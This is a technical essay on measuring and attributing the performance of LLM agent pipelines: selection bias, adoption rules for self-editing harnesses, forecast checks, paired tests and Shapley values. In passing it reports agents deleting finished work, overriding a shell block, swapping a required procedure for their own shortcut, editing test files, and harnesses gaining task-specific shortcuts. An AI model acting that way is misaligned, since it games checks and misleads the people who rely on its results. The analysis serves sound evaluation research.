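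Ablations measure a component's average effect, so they don't show why one particular pipeline got a high score. For example, removing GLOW's graph network lowered its average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. To investigate a single pipeline's score, a developer could edit its prompts or code and run the predictor again. The Agentic Predictor takes about 0.05 milliseconds per estimate, so testing thousands of such edits is practical.

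These edits would show what affects the predicted score, not what affects the pipeline's actual performance. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, pipelines with longer prompts typically scored about 12 percentage points higher on held-out searches. The study doesn't claim that length alone causes the improvement. Longer prompts may contain more useful instructions, in which case padding a prompt would raise the predicted score without improving the pipeline.

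### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The chosen pipeline's estimate is too high on average when the choice goes to the highest estimate, even if each individual estimate is unbiased. Each test result is the pipeline's true accuracy plus an error due to chance. The errors average zero across all pipelines, but a pipeline with a positive error is more likely to be chosen.

Suppose ten pipelines all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the selector tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

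√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The errors roughly follow a bell curve. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

70% + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77%

The log would show a winner at 77%, although every pipeline is equally good and the winner would get about 70% of new tasks right. The bias grows with the number of pipelines and shrinks as more test tasks are used.

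| Equally good pipelines (true accuracy 70%) | Expected best score, 100 tasks each | Expected best score, 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 77% | 73% |
| 100 | 81% | 75% |

These figures assume independent errors. If all the pipelines answer the same tasks, an easy set raises every score without helping any one pipeline win. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the bias for ten pipelines on 100 tasks would fall from 7 points to about 5.

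Picking the highest score can still be a good policy when the pipelines differ in true accuracy. Suppose the ten true accuracies also vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The winner would then score about 80% on average and have a true accuracy of about 75%. It would be better than the average pipeline, but by only half as much as its logged score suggests. This bias is small when one pipeline is far ahead, but the best candidates are often close, which makes it larger. Wang and colleagues found that AFlow's best pipeline for a set of school mathematics problems scored 96.6% on the test questions, while its top five averaged 95.9%.

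The highest predicted score also tends to be too high, and adding test tasks doesn't fix this because the errors come from the predictor. Predictions take little compute, which encourages much larger searches, and these increase the bias. If a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of 1,000 predictions for equally good pipelines will be about 16 points too high on average.

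Testing the chosen pipeline on fresh tasks, which played no part in the choice, removes the bias. In the example with ten equal pipelines, the chosen one would score 70% on average over 100 fresh tasks, still with a standard error of 4.6 points. If the selector retests several finalists and picks the one with the highest new score, the bias returns and the winner needs another fresh test. Finding out whether the winner is better than the runner-up requires testing both on the fresh tasks.

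### Conditions for adopting a change

A fresh test gives a fair estimate, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. A change might fix some failures but break tasks that used to work, so the rule requires evidence that performance will improve over all user tasks.

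It uses three estimates from a sample of those tasks. *Z* is the current failure rate. *L* is how much the overall score changes because of results on tasks where the agent fails. *D* is the average size of the change on tasks where it succeeds, counting gains as well as losses. The rule accepts a change only if *L* is at least a threshold τ, *D* is at most a threshold δ, and

guaranteed gain = τ − ε<sub>L</sub> − (1 − Z + ε<sub>Z</sub>) × (δ + ε<sub>D</sub>) > 0

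Each ε is a margin of error for the corresponding estimate. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the permitted change on previously successful tasks is a loss.

For example, suppose the failure rate is 30%, the required contribution from failed tasks is 8 percentage points, and the permitted change on successful tasks is 3 points. With error margins of 2 points each for *L* and *Z* and 1 point for *D*, the guaranteed gain is 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.04 = 0.031, or about 3 points. If a smaller sample raised the margins for *L* and *D* to 5 and 3 points, the result would be −0.013, and the agent would have to keep its current version.

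Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of adopting a change whose true gain is below the guaranteed amount stays within a set limit. The validation tasks must represent actual use, and the agent needs new reference data after each adoption because the updated agent may fail on different tasks.

Confidence bounds for several candidates must hold for all of them at once to protect against the bias from picking the winner. For the ten equal pipelines, a joint confidence level of 95% puts each lower bound about 2.6 standard errors below the score. The winner's score of 77% would have a lower bound of about 66%, so it wouldn't count as evidence of an accuracy above 70%.

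The rule is cautious enough to block some real improvements. When an agent already performs very well, the remaining possible gain may be too small to cover the permitted losses and the margins of error. Cai and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that uses evidence of each candidate's own losses. Their main rule also compares each change only with the current version, so it may adopt a real improvement that is worse than a change it rejects.

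### Missing outcomes for rejected pipelines

The log must record each prediction before the run so that it can be checked later. A number added afterwards could have been chosen to match the result. The log must also include each prediction's uncertainty, so that a reader can tell an ordinary error from a sign that the predictor is unreliable. It must include the rejected pipelines and their predictions as well. For example, if a selector ranks three pipelines by predicted accuracy and runs only the first, the log must still list the other two with their predicted accuracies.

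| Pipeline | Prediction before the run | 90% range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 80% | 72–88% | 79% |
| B | 74% | 66–82% | Not run |
| C | 66% | 58–74% | Not run |

The outcome supports the prediction for A, but it doesn't show that A was the best choice. That depends on whether B and C would have scored below 79%. The log would be the same whether B's true accuracy were 68% or 82%, both within B's predicted range.

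Collecting more outcomes for chosen pipelines doesn't solve this problem. The selector is likely to run a pipeline that the predictor overrates, which exposes the error, but it is likely to reject one that the predictor underrates, so that error stays hidden. The predictions for chosen pipelines could therefore be accurate for years while the selector keeps rejecting a better design.

A rejected pipeline can still be run to see how it would have performed, provided the log stores its code, prompts and model versions and those models are still available. Running B on the same tasks as A would allow a direct comparison. Running a random sample of rejected pipelines would also show how often the predictor underrates good ones.

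Systems that search by testing already have many of these outcomes but usually discard them. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* points out that search programs such as AFlow discard more than 95% of the pipelines they evaluate. The study kept all 20 pipelines from each search, including failures, and the whole collection cost about $4,454 to run. Those records let researchers compare chosen pipelines with rejected ones.

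## Predictions attached to single design changes

A selector that improves a pipeline through a series of edits can predict which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. This is a narrower prediction than a score for the whole pipeline, and it can be checked against the next test run. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records such a prediction with every edit, and the paper compares the predictions with the results.

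### One round of editing

Lin and colleagues keep the model, GPT-5.4, fixed and let the system rewrite a coding agent's harness, the layer of instructions, tools, memory and checks around the model. The harness starts with only a short prompt and one tool for running shell commands. Each component has its own file, so the system can edit or restore it without changing the rest.

Each round begins with the coding agent attempting all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice. The tasks are command-line jobs in programming, system administration and scientific computing, and automated tests determine whether each attempt passes. A second agent, the debugger, reads the logs and reports a likely cause for each failure. A third agent then edits the harness and describes each edit in a file called the change manifest.

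One task, path-tracing, asks for a program that renders an image. In the fourth round, the coding agent failed it twice. Both times it produced a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The editing agent responded with two edits. The first added a rule to the prompt against resetting finished work, and the second made the shell tool block commands that would do so. The manifest entry for the second edit is summarised below.

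| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent reached a state that would pass, then ran destructive clean-up commands |
| Supposed cause | A written rule alone does not stop the agent from doing this |
| Edit | After a successful final check, the shell tool blocks commands that would delete the checked files |
| Expected fixes | path-tracing, configure-git-webserver, polyglot-rust-c, large-scale-text-editing |
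| Expected breakages | A list of tasks at risk (not included in the published summary) |

In the next round, the coding agent passed path-tracing both times. Two of the other three tasks also recovered. The web server task recovered only partly, because the agent could still override the block.

Before the next edits, the software compares the expected fixes and breakages with the actual ones. The published algorithm then reverts edits that failed. In practice, the decision depends largely on the editing agent, whose instructions let it keep, improve or revert each earlier edit. Liu (2026), one of the developers, says in a blog post also titled *Agentic Harness Engineering* that the system reverts changes the agent judges harmful in a "holistic review". By the seventh round, for example, the score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%, but the agent kept its two main mechanisms and patched them.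 The best harness from the ten rounds scored 77.0%, up from 69.7% at the start.

### How often the forecasts came true

Lin and colleagues checked the forecasts over nine rounds. The agent predicted 43 breakages, of which 5 happened, so its precision (the share of predicted events that happened) was 5/43, or 11.6%. Another 40 breakages happened that it had not predicted, so its recall (the share of actual events that it had predicted) was 5/45, or 11.1%. The table gives averages over the rounds, so the table's precision figure for breakages is slightly different.

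| | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Breakages | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent predicts fixes about five times as well as chance but fails to foresee most breakages. They don't define the random guesses, but the numbers match guesses drawn from all 89 tasks. Nine rounds of 89 tasks give 801 opportunities for a breakage, and 45/801 is 5.6%. By the same arithmetic, the figures for fixes imply about 52 actual fixes and 85 predicted ones, roughly 28 of them correct.

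This baseline is too weak for fixes, because only a failing task can be fixed and the agent knows which tasks failed. At the start, 30.3% of attempts failed. That is 27 tasks if each failed both times, or 54 if each failed only once. The middle rows of the next table show estimates, not taken from the paper, of how well random guesses among those tasks would do. The paper doesn't say whether going from one pass to two counts as a fix.

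| Source of the predictions | Precision for fixes | Recall for fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all 89 tasks (published) | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Guesses among 54 failing tasks (estimate) | 11% | 17% |
| Guesses among 27 failing tasks (estimate) | 21% | 35% |
| Editing agent | 33.7% | 51.4% |

The agent's advantage shrinks from about five times to between one and a half and three times. It could be even smaller in later rounds, when fewer tasks were failing and a guess among them would be right more often. The forecasts probably still contain information, since guessing would have produced about 9 to 18 correct predictions and the agent made 28. Precision and recall ranged from almost zero in some rounds to almost perfect in others.

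There is very little evidence of foresight in predicting breakages. Random guesses among passing tasks would have a precision of about 6% to 8%, so 43 of them would include five or more correct guesses roughly 10% to 30% of the time.

Precision is a harsh standard here, however, because the manifest has a field for tasks "at risk" but none for their probability of breaking. A task with a 12% chance of breaking may deserve a warning, even though that warning will usually count as a false prediction. The agent may also have designed its edits to protect the tasks it had flagged. Neither point explains the 40 breakages it missed. If the estimate of 52 fixes is right, the 45 breakages cancelled out most of them and left a net gain of about 7 tasks, which fits the overall improvement of 7.3 percentage points.

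### Chance and simultaneous edits

A task's result can change between rounds by chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, whichever harness it uses. With two attempts per round, its number of passes would rise from one round to the next about 31% of the time and fall about 31% of the time. The editing agent's instructions describe tasks with one pass and one failure as the most valuable to work on, because comparing the two logs can reveal what went wrong. These tasks are also especially likely to change by chance, so a forecast about them will sometimes come true even if the edit does nothing.

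Later rounds can help separate luck from real improvement. The coding agent passed a database recovery task in one of two attempts at the start and in both attempts after the first edits. An unchanged agent with a 50% pass rate would pass both attempts a quarter of the time. But the agent then passed both attempts in every later round, which is much stronger evidence of real improvement. The manifest had not listed this task among the expected fixes, so if the improvement counts as a fix, it is also a missed prediction.

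Chance also affects overall scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran each of ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2 eight times and found standard deviations between repetitions of 1.7 to 4.8 points. A fall of 2.8 points, like the one before the seventh round's patches, could easily be due to chance.

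They also reran the method of Lin and colleagues with two other starting harnesses, and it improved the average score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 4.4 and 2.1 points. Across four editing methods, two harnesses and two sets of tasks, all 16 final agents solved some tasks that the original agent never had, but failed every attempt at some that the original had solved. So it seems normal for this kind of editing to break some tasks that worked before.

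Faulty tasks are another source of misleading results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the benchmark repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The faults included instructions that didn't match the tests and changes in external software. If an external package changed between two rounds, an edit could get the credit or blame for the effect.

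A simple control would be to run the unchanged harness for another round and count how many tasks improve or get worse. Forecasts would have to beat that rate on the same kinds of tasks to show that the agent had anticipated the effect of its edits.

Even when an improvement is real, it may be unclear which edit caused it. In the fifth round, the prompt rule and the shell block were expected to produce the same four fixes, so the success of those fixes supported both entries equally. In the logs of both successful path-tracing attempts, the coding agent tried to delete the image again and the shell tool stopped it. The prompt rule evidently hadn't kept the agent from trying, so the block is the likely cause.

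Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, use a similar manifest but check the predictions for a round's edits as a group. *Self-Harness* (2026) tests each edit in a separate copy of the harness and compares that copy with the current version, using repeated runs and tasks the editing agent has not seen. It then merges the compatible edits that pass. The merged harness needs its own test because Wang, Wang and colleagues found that an edit's benefit can change when it is combined with others.

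### A correct forecast with a doubtful reason

If an edit fixes the tasks it was meant to fix, and repeated tests rule out chance and other edits as the cause, the result supports the prediction. The explanation of how the edit works could still be wrong.

In the manifest's sixth round, for example, the editing agent predicted that extending the shell block to finished scripts would fix the coding agent's failures on mcmc-sampling-stan, a task that asks for a script that estimates two numbers by random sampling. The coding agent had failed all ten attempts in the first five rounds. It then passed both attempts in that round and in each of the next four rounds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

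According to the published entry, the problem was that the agent rewrote or reran a working script after checking it. The published steps of a failed attempt show a different problem. The agent calculated the two numbers by another method, stopped the sampling script before it finished, and submitted the calculated numbers. The shell block protects a script only after a successful final check, and the steps include no such check before the agent stopped the script.

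Another edit from the same round fits the failure better, because it warns the agent when the agent replaces the required procedure with its own. But that explanation is also incomplete, because the automated test reruns the script from scratch, so letting the script finish would not by itself have corrected its results. The forecast was right, but the mechanism given in the manifest doesn't match the failure.

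Yang and colleagues treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis and argue that a wrong one typically wastes only one round, because the resulting edit usually doesn't produce the predicted result and the system reverts it. This protects against ineffective edits, but not against edits that work for some other reason. In their system, for example, coding agents sometimes change a test file, which prevents the grading software from installing its hidden tests, so a correct repair fails. In the agent's log, this looks like an ordinary wrong answer. A debugger might conclude that the agent had misunderstood the bug and suggest an instruction to make smaller changes. If the agent then left the test file alone, the task would pass, which would appear to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

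An edit can also help because it contains hints about particular tasks, even if the stated reason for it sounds general. Liu describes an early version of the system that worked on only 30 tasks and ended up with a shortcut for calculating Fibonacci numbers and a workflow template for one machine learning program. Testing on new tasks can expose this problem, which forecasts about the same tasks can't do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the method on 45 tasks, used 10 more to pick the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34, where the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the edits. Their version allowed only one attempt per task in each round, so it had less evidence to learn from than the original.

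Checking the mechanism requires evidence about the agent's behaviour as well as its score. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) describes a system that considers one proposal at a time and checks in the new logs whether the targeted behaviour improved. An edit that passes must pass again on a new batch of tasks. This would catch an edit that raised the score without changing the targeted behaviour, but it wouldn't prove that the change in behaviour caused the higher score. Better diagnoses help too. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) reports that its editing agent misidentified causes and made ineffective changes when it could not compare failed attempts with reference solutions.

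A successful forecast provides almost no evidence about whether the stated reason led the agent to make the edit. Lin and colleagues' instructions require failure evidence for every change, so the agent has to cite some even if the idea came from elsewhere. The system also gives the editing agent ideas from the web. During the first round, a research agent searches for techniques that leading coding agents use and writes them up for the editing agent. The research agent's instructions mention checks before finishing and the detection of repeated failures, and the editing agent later added both. The manifest has no field for such sources. Wang, Zhu and colleagues turned off this research in their experiments so that any gains would come from feedback on the tasks.

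The editing agent may also get the supposed cause second-hand. Liu reports that for about 56% of failed tasks, the agent relied on the debugger's diagnosis without reopening the original log. Giving it deliberately wrong diagnoses, much as Melcer and colleagues used wrong answers to test critiques, would show whether the diagnoses influence its edits. If the agent made the same edits, the diagnoses in the manifest would not explain them.

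Fu and colleagues recommend that every edit come with a contract that names the component, the targeted failure, the predicted improvement, the behaviour it must preserve, a test that could prove it wrong, and a way to undo the edit. Their goals for future work include causal evidence for why an edit helped.

### A forecaster that learns from its errors

In Lin and colleagues' system, the editing agent sees how its last forecasts turned out, but its forecasting method stays the same. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate forecasting program, the Improvement Dynamics Model, that the system revises as results come in. They add it to HyperAgents, an existing system in which one agent solves tasks and another, the meta agent, edits the code of both.

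The forecaster is a program that calls a language model with fixed weights. It reads the proposed code change, the current agent's results and the history of earlier changes. For each coding task, it assigns probabilities to four outcomes: the agent's solution passes the tests, the solution fails them, the agent doesn't finish, or it finishes without a solution. The predicted score is the average probability of passing across the tasks. The forecaster predicts the effect of one specific change, unlike the graph-based predictors of whole pipelines.

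The system subtracts the forecaster's average past overestimate from the predicted score. If the result is below the current agent's actual score, the system shows the forecast to the meta agent and gives it one chance to revise the change. Suppose the current agent solves 30% of the tasks, and the forecaster predicts 34% but has overestimated by 6 points on average. The corrected prediction is 28%, so the meta agent gets a chance to revise. The system then makes and stores a new forecast, and tests the revised agent however low that forecast is.

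Every five changes, the meta agent rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions based on its past errors. The new version must predict the results of the next five changes from the information available before each test. It replaces the old version only if its probabilities are more accurate and its score predictions, corrected for average bias, are no worse.

On coding tasks, the new version had a lower Brier loss than the old one in 19 of 28 comparisons. If the two versions were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the new version would do better in at least 19 about 4% of the time. In selected runs across the study's four task types, the final forecaster's loss was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the original's. However, that comparison used changes from the first five generations, and the final forecaster may have learned from those same records.

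These are relative improvements, and the forecasts can still be poor. In one coding example, an update reduced the Brier loss from 0.617 to 0.595 on new changes. This loss sums the squared errors for all four outcomes, so assigning 25% to each would score 0.75. Assigning 50% each to passing and failing the tests would score 0.50 whenever one of those two happened.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts depend on the proposed change or only on the agent's earlier results. They hid the change from the forecaster for 15 edits in runs that combined reviewing papers with designing rewards for a simulated robot. Showing it the change reduced the loss by 16%, so the forecaster did use information about the edit, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the sample is small. The same test would be useful for Lin and colleagues' manifest. If a model could name the next round's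 fixes equally well without seeing the edits, the forecasts would be weak evidence of what the edits do.

The gains in task performance were largest for coding. Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 generations and averaged the best score so far across each run. The median of these averages was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 for HyperAgents alone. Full runs with the forecaster used more than three times as many tokens, and with equal token budgets its advantage was 10.9%. On 166 new coding tasks, the original agent scored 16.3%. The agents chosen from these runs scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the forecaster and 5.4 points higher without it.

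Part of this gain comes from letting the meta agent recheck its work. The table shows how often newly edited agents solved a fixed set of ten coding tasks.

| Version | Second look at the change | Forecast shown | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents | Never | No | 17.00% |
| Revision without forecasts | Always | No | 29.25% |
| Revision with forecasts | Always | Yes | 36.50% |
| Main system | When the predicted score is low | Yes | 29.50% |

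The second and third rows suggest that the forecast helps beyond the second look alone. But the main system's advantage over revision without forecasts is uncertain. With equal token budgets, the medians of the best-so-far measure differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −6.3 to 4.8).

One revision shows why the effect of a forecast is hard to isolate. The meta agent had introduced a syntax error, and the forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of remaining unfinished. The meta agent then repaired the error. It had already noticed the error but had run out of tool calls, so it might have made the same repair without seeing the forecast. However, it is certain why the meta agent got another chance to revise, because a fixed rule decides this by comparing the corrected prediction with the current score.

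The forecaster can write explanations, which are optional for coding, but the system scores only its numerical forecasts. Updates can therefore make the forecasts more accurate without making the explanations more faithful. In one coding run, an update added each task's past success rate to the forecaster's input. For a task called Beer Song, the updated forecaster lowered the predicted chance of success from 57% to 32%, and the agent's solution failed. A low past success rate could produce that forecast even if the forecaster had misunderstood the edit.

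## Swapping components and measuring the difference

A forecaster can predict the result of an edit without showing which part of the pipeline produces it. Finding that part requires changing one thing and measuring the effect. A developer can change an input and recompute the selector's choice, or replace a component and rerun the pipeline. These two experiments can support opposite conclusions.

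### Two experiments that can disagree

In the invented document example, pipeline A uses embedding search, a large reranker and a checker. Pipeline B uses keyword search and the same checker, with no reranker. The selector chose A as the more accurate pipeline within its limit of 2 cents per question. The table shows both experiments on two of A's components, using some more invented figures.

| Component of A | Change an input and recompute the choice | Change the component and rerun A |
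|---|---|---|
| Large reranker | Its price rises by 0.5 cents, which takes A to 2.1 cents and over the limit. The selector picks B. | Without it, accuracy stays at 82%. |
| Checker | With the checker off, A's score is 75% and B's is 65%. The selector still picks A. | Without it, accuracy falls from 82% to 75%. |

The reranker can change the choice between A and B, although it adds nothing to accuracy. The checker adds 7 points to accuracy but doesn't affect the choice, because both pipelines have one. A manager needs the middle column to understand why the company has A, and the last column to decide what to cut.

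Recomputing a choice takes only arithmetic if the selector is a fixed rule, as with Topaz, but it takes more work if the selector searches. Suppose B scored 72% in the second trial, and someone asks what would have happened if it had scored 85%. Applying the final rule to the log with the new score gives B. But a search that uses past scores to pick new candidates would then have tried more pipelines with keyword search, and might have chosen one that isn't in the log. A full answer requires rerunning the search from the second trial onwards, several times if it involves chance.

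### Making the comparison fair

Rerunning a pipeline with one component replaced isolates that component's effect only if everything else starts out the same, including the questions, documents, model versions, time limits and grading method. The steps after the replaced component should still run again, because they now receive different input. A new retriever, for example, changes the passages that the answering model reads, and the effect of those passages is part of the retriever's effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that every rerun can lead the later model calls to respond differently, which adds cost and random variation.

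Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero doesn't remove this variation. Small differences in how servers round and group their calculations can still cause it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran identical coding agents ten times at that setting, and one of them solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of 500 tasks, depending on the run. In one pair of runs, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. It went on to search a single file and fail in one run, and to search the whole folder and succeed in the other. A developer who had swapped a component between those two runs would have wrongly attributed the difference to the swap.

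Prompts raise a harder problem, because they usually suit the model they were written for. Hart and Weeger's detailed prompt, for example, helped three answering models and did almost nothing for a fourth. Suppose the company's current model scores 82% and a new one scores 76% with the same prompt, but 85% after 20 rounds of prompt tuning. The 76% is the score the company would get if it swapped the models and kept the prompt. The 85% is what the new model can score after tuning, but comparing it with 82% is unfair unless the old model also gets 20 more rounds. The tuning should use different questions from the test, or the score will be too high for the same reason that the winner of a search scores too high.

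Other settings can also favour the old component. Lin, Liu and colleagues improved a coding agent's harness using GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning level, then tested it with the same model at other levels. The gain over the original harness was 7.3 percentage points at "high" but only 2.3 at both "medium" and "extra high". They attribute the smaller gain at "extra high" to attempts that ran past the time limit and counted as failures. The swap therefore partly measured the effect of a time limit that suited the "high" level.

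### How many questions a small difference needs

Suppose one version of a pipeline answers 70% of questions correctly and another answers 73%. If each version gets its own random sample of questions, the number each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear to differ in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real difference of this size) at 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.407 / 0.0009, or about 3,500 runs per version.

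Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number, because a question that both get right or both get wrong no longer adds noise to the comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for such paired tests, which subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the square bracket, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results. With a correlation of 0.5, about 1,780 questions would be enough. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15.

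Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of multiplying a calculator's answer for unpaired samples by 1 − ρ. Three of the five formulas and tools in the comparison return a figure that doesn't suit this adjustment, so the result is half the right number. For telling 60% from 65% at a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

At A's price of 1.6 cents per question, 3,500 runs would cost only $56. The bigger obstacle is writing that many questions with known answers, and the company has 500. With those, it could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between versions scoring near 70% without pairing, or nearly 6 points with pairing at a correlation of 0.5. If A scores 82% both with and without its reranker on the same 500 questions, the 95% margin of error at that correlation is about 3.4 points either way, so the test rules out a large benefit from the reranker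 but not one of 2 points.

The questions may also not be independent, since ten questions about one document tend to succeed or fail together. When Kotawala accounted for grouping by subject on another leaderboard, the number of neighbouring ranks that the benchmark was too small to separate reliably rose from four to six out of nine. Testing several components further increases the number of runs needed. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across four swaps, each could be tested at the 1.25% level, which would increase 3,500 unpaired runs to about 5,000.

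Running each question several times can partly make up for having too few questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would need to differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance with unpaired single runs. Pairing the models' results by question or averaging over runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

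Repetition helps this much because variation in a model's answers between runs is usually the larger source of noise when similar models face the same questions. But it can't correct an unrepresentative set of questions. If 300 of the company's 500 questions are about holiday leave, more runs will mostly give a more precise measure of performance on holiday leave. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 software tasks takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures have the same limit, because they cover only the variation between runs on those tasks.

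### Components that depend on each other

Even a perfectly precise swap measures a component's effect only in the pipeline tested. Suppose the company adds a step that labels each passage with its date, and an instruction for the answering model to prefer the newest passage. Neither has any effect alone, but together they raise accuracy from 70% to 80%.

Removing either component from the finished pipeline costs 10 points, which would suggest that the two are worth 20 points in total. Adding either one to the original pipeline gains nothing, which would suggest that both are useless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the orders in which the components could arrive. Whichever comes first gains 0 and whichever comes second gains 10, so each gets a value of 5. For *n* components, the value of component *i* is

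φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, including the empty set. |S| is the number of components in S, and v is the pipeline's score with a given set in place. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the components in S come before *i*. The values always add up to the total gain, which is 10 points here.

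Components can also duplicate each other. Suppose adding the large reranker to keyword search would raise accuracy from 72% to 80% by moving good passages up from the bottom of the list. Embedding search already puts those passages near the top, so it reaches 82% with or without the reranker.

| Pair of components | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Cost of removing each from both | Shapley values |
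|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date labels, instruction | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Embedding search, large reranker | 72% | 82% | 80% | 82% | 2 and 0 | 6 and 4 |

The reranker gets a Shapley value of 4 points, yet the company can remove it from A without losing any accuracy. The value averages the reranker's effect over several pipelines, including ones that nobody plans to run. Someone deciding whether to keep a component in a particular pipeline should remove it from that pipeline and measure the result.

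*SkillShapley* (2026), which applies the method to the steps in an agent's written instructions, notes that a high value can also mislead when each step depends on the one before it. Removing a middle step may make the whole pipeline fail, so the step gets a large value for being structurally necessary. Removing the answering model from the document pipeline would cut its accuracy to zero, but this shows only that something has to write an answer. Replacing that model with a cheap alternative is more informative.

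### All 16 combinations of four modules

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use replacement in this way in *Who's the MVP?*. Their benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into four modules. Planning breaks the task into parts, reasoning works out what to do next, action turns that into a concrete command, and reflection reviews failures. A small model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four modules by default. The researchers substitute a test model in every possible subset of modules, which gives 2⁴ = 16 agents, and compute each module's Shapley value from the 16 success rates.

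They tested nine models, all now old, on more than 1,500 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five of the seven task groups. Its last four columns are Shapley values in percentage points. The robot scores are rewards, not success rates.

| Task | Default model in all places | Claude in all places | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 26.3% | 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
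| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Formal proofs | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |

Which component gains most from the stronger model depends on the task. The action component gains most in formal proofs, because the commands must follow a strict syntax, while the reasoning component gains most in operating system tasks, because the agent has to work out much of the situation as it goes.

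The effect of swapping one module depended substantially on the others. On the algebra problems, using Claude only for planning lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, although its planning value for mathematics as a whole is positive. A larger model can also reduce performance. When Llama 3 70B replaced the 8B version in all four modules, success at ordering airline tickets fell from 19.9% to 1.6%, and the action module had a value of −27.5 points.

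Yang and colleagues argue that the values are a reliable guide to building better agents. They combined high-value modules from different models and compared the resulting agent with single-model agents. The combined agent beat all of them on four of the seven task groups and tied with Claude on two. On mathematics it scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5 32B alone scored 86.6%. Each module's value is calculated from combinations with the default model, so it doesn't show how well the module will work with modules from other models.

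The values depend on the default model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced Llama as the default on the robot tasks, 92% of the pairs of test models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Many of the small values may be noise as well. The shopping group has 110 tasks, so each success rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the errors in the 16 rates were independent, a Shapley value would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, though using the same tasks for every combination should reduce it. Even so, the reflection values for shopping, which range from −4.0 to 2.4 across the nine models, are weak evidence that reflection helps or hurts.

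The number of combinations doubles with every added component, so ten components would need 1,024 pipelines. Jiang and colleagues propose avoiding the reruns by having a language model read the record of a single run and trace each scored part of the output back to the agents that introduced or transformed its content. If an answer needed a fact from one agent and a conclusion from another, the two agents share the credit equally. An agent that only rephrased the fact gets no credit if the conclusion didn't depend on the rephrasing.

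In a medical workflow with three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than computing the Shapley values from reruns, and the two rankings agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same values under certain conditions, including that the order of the agents doesn't matter. Outside those conditions, the method shows which agent's material the answer used, but not what would have happened without that agent, since another might have supplied the same fact.

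### Taking an improved harness apart

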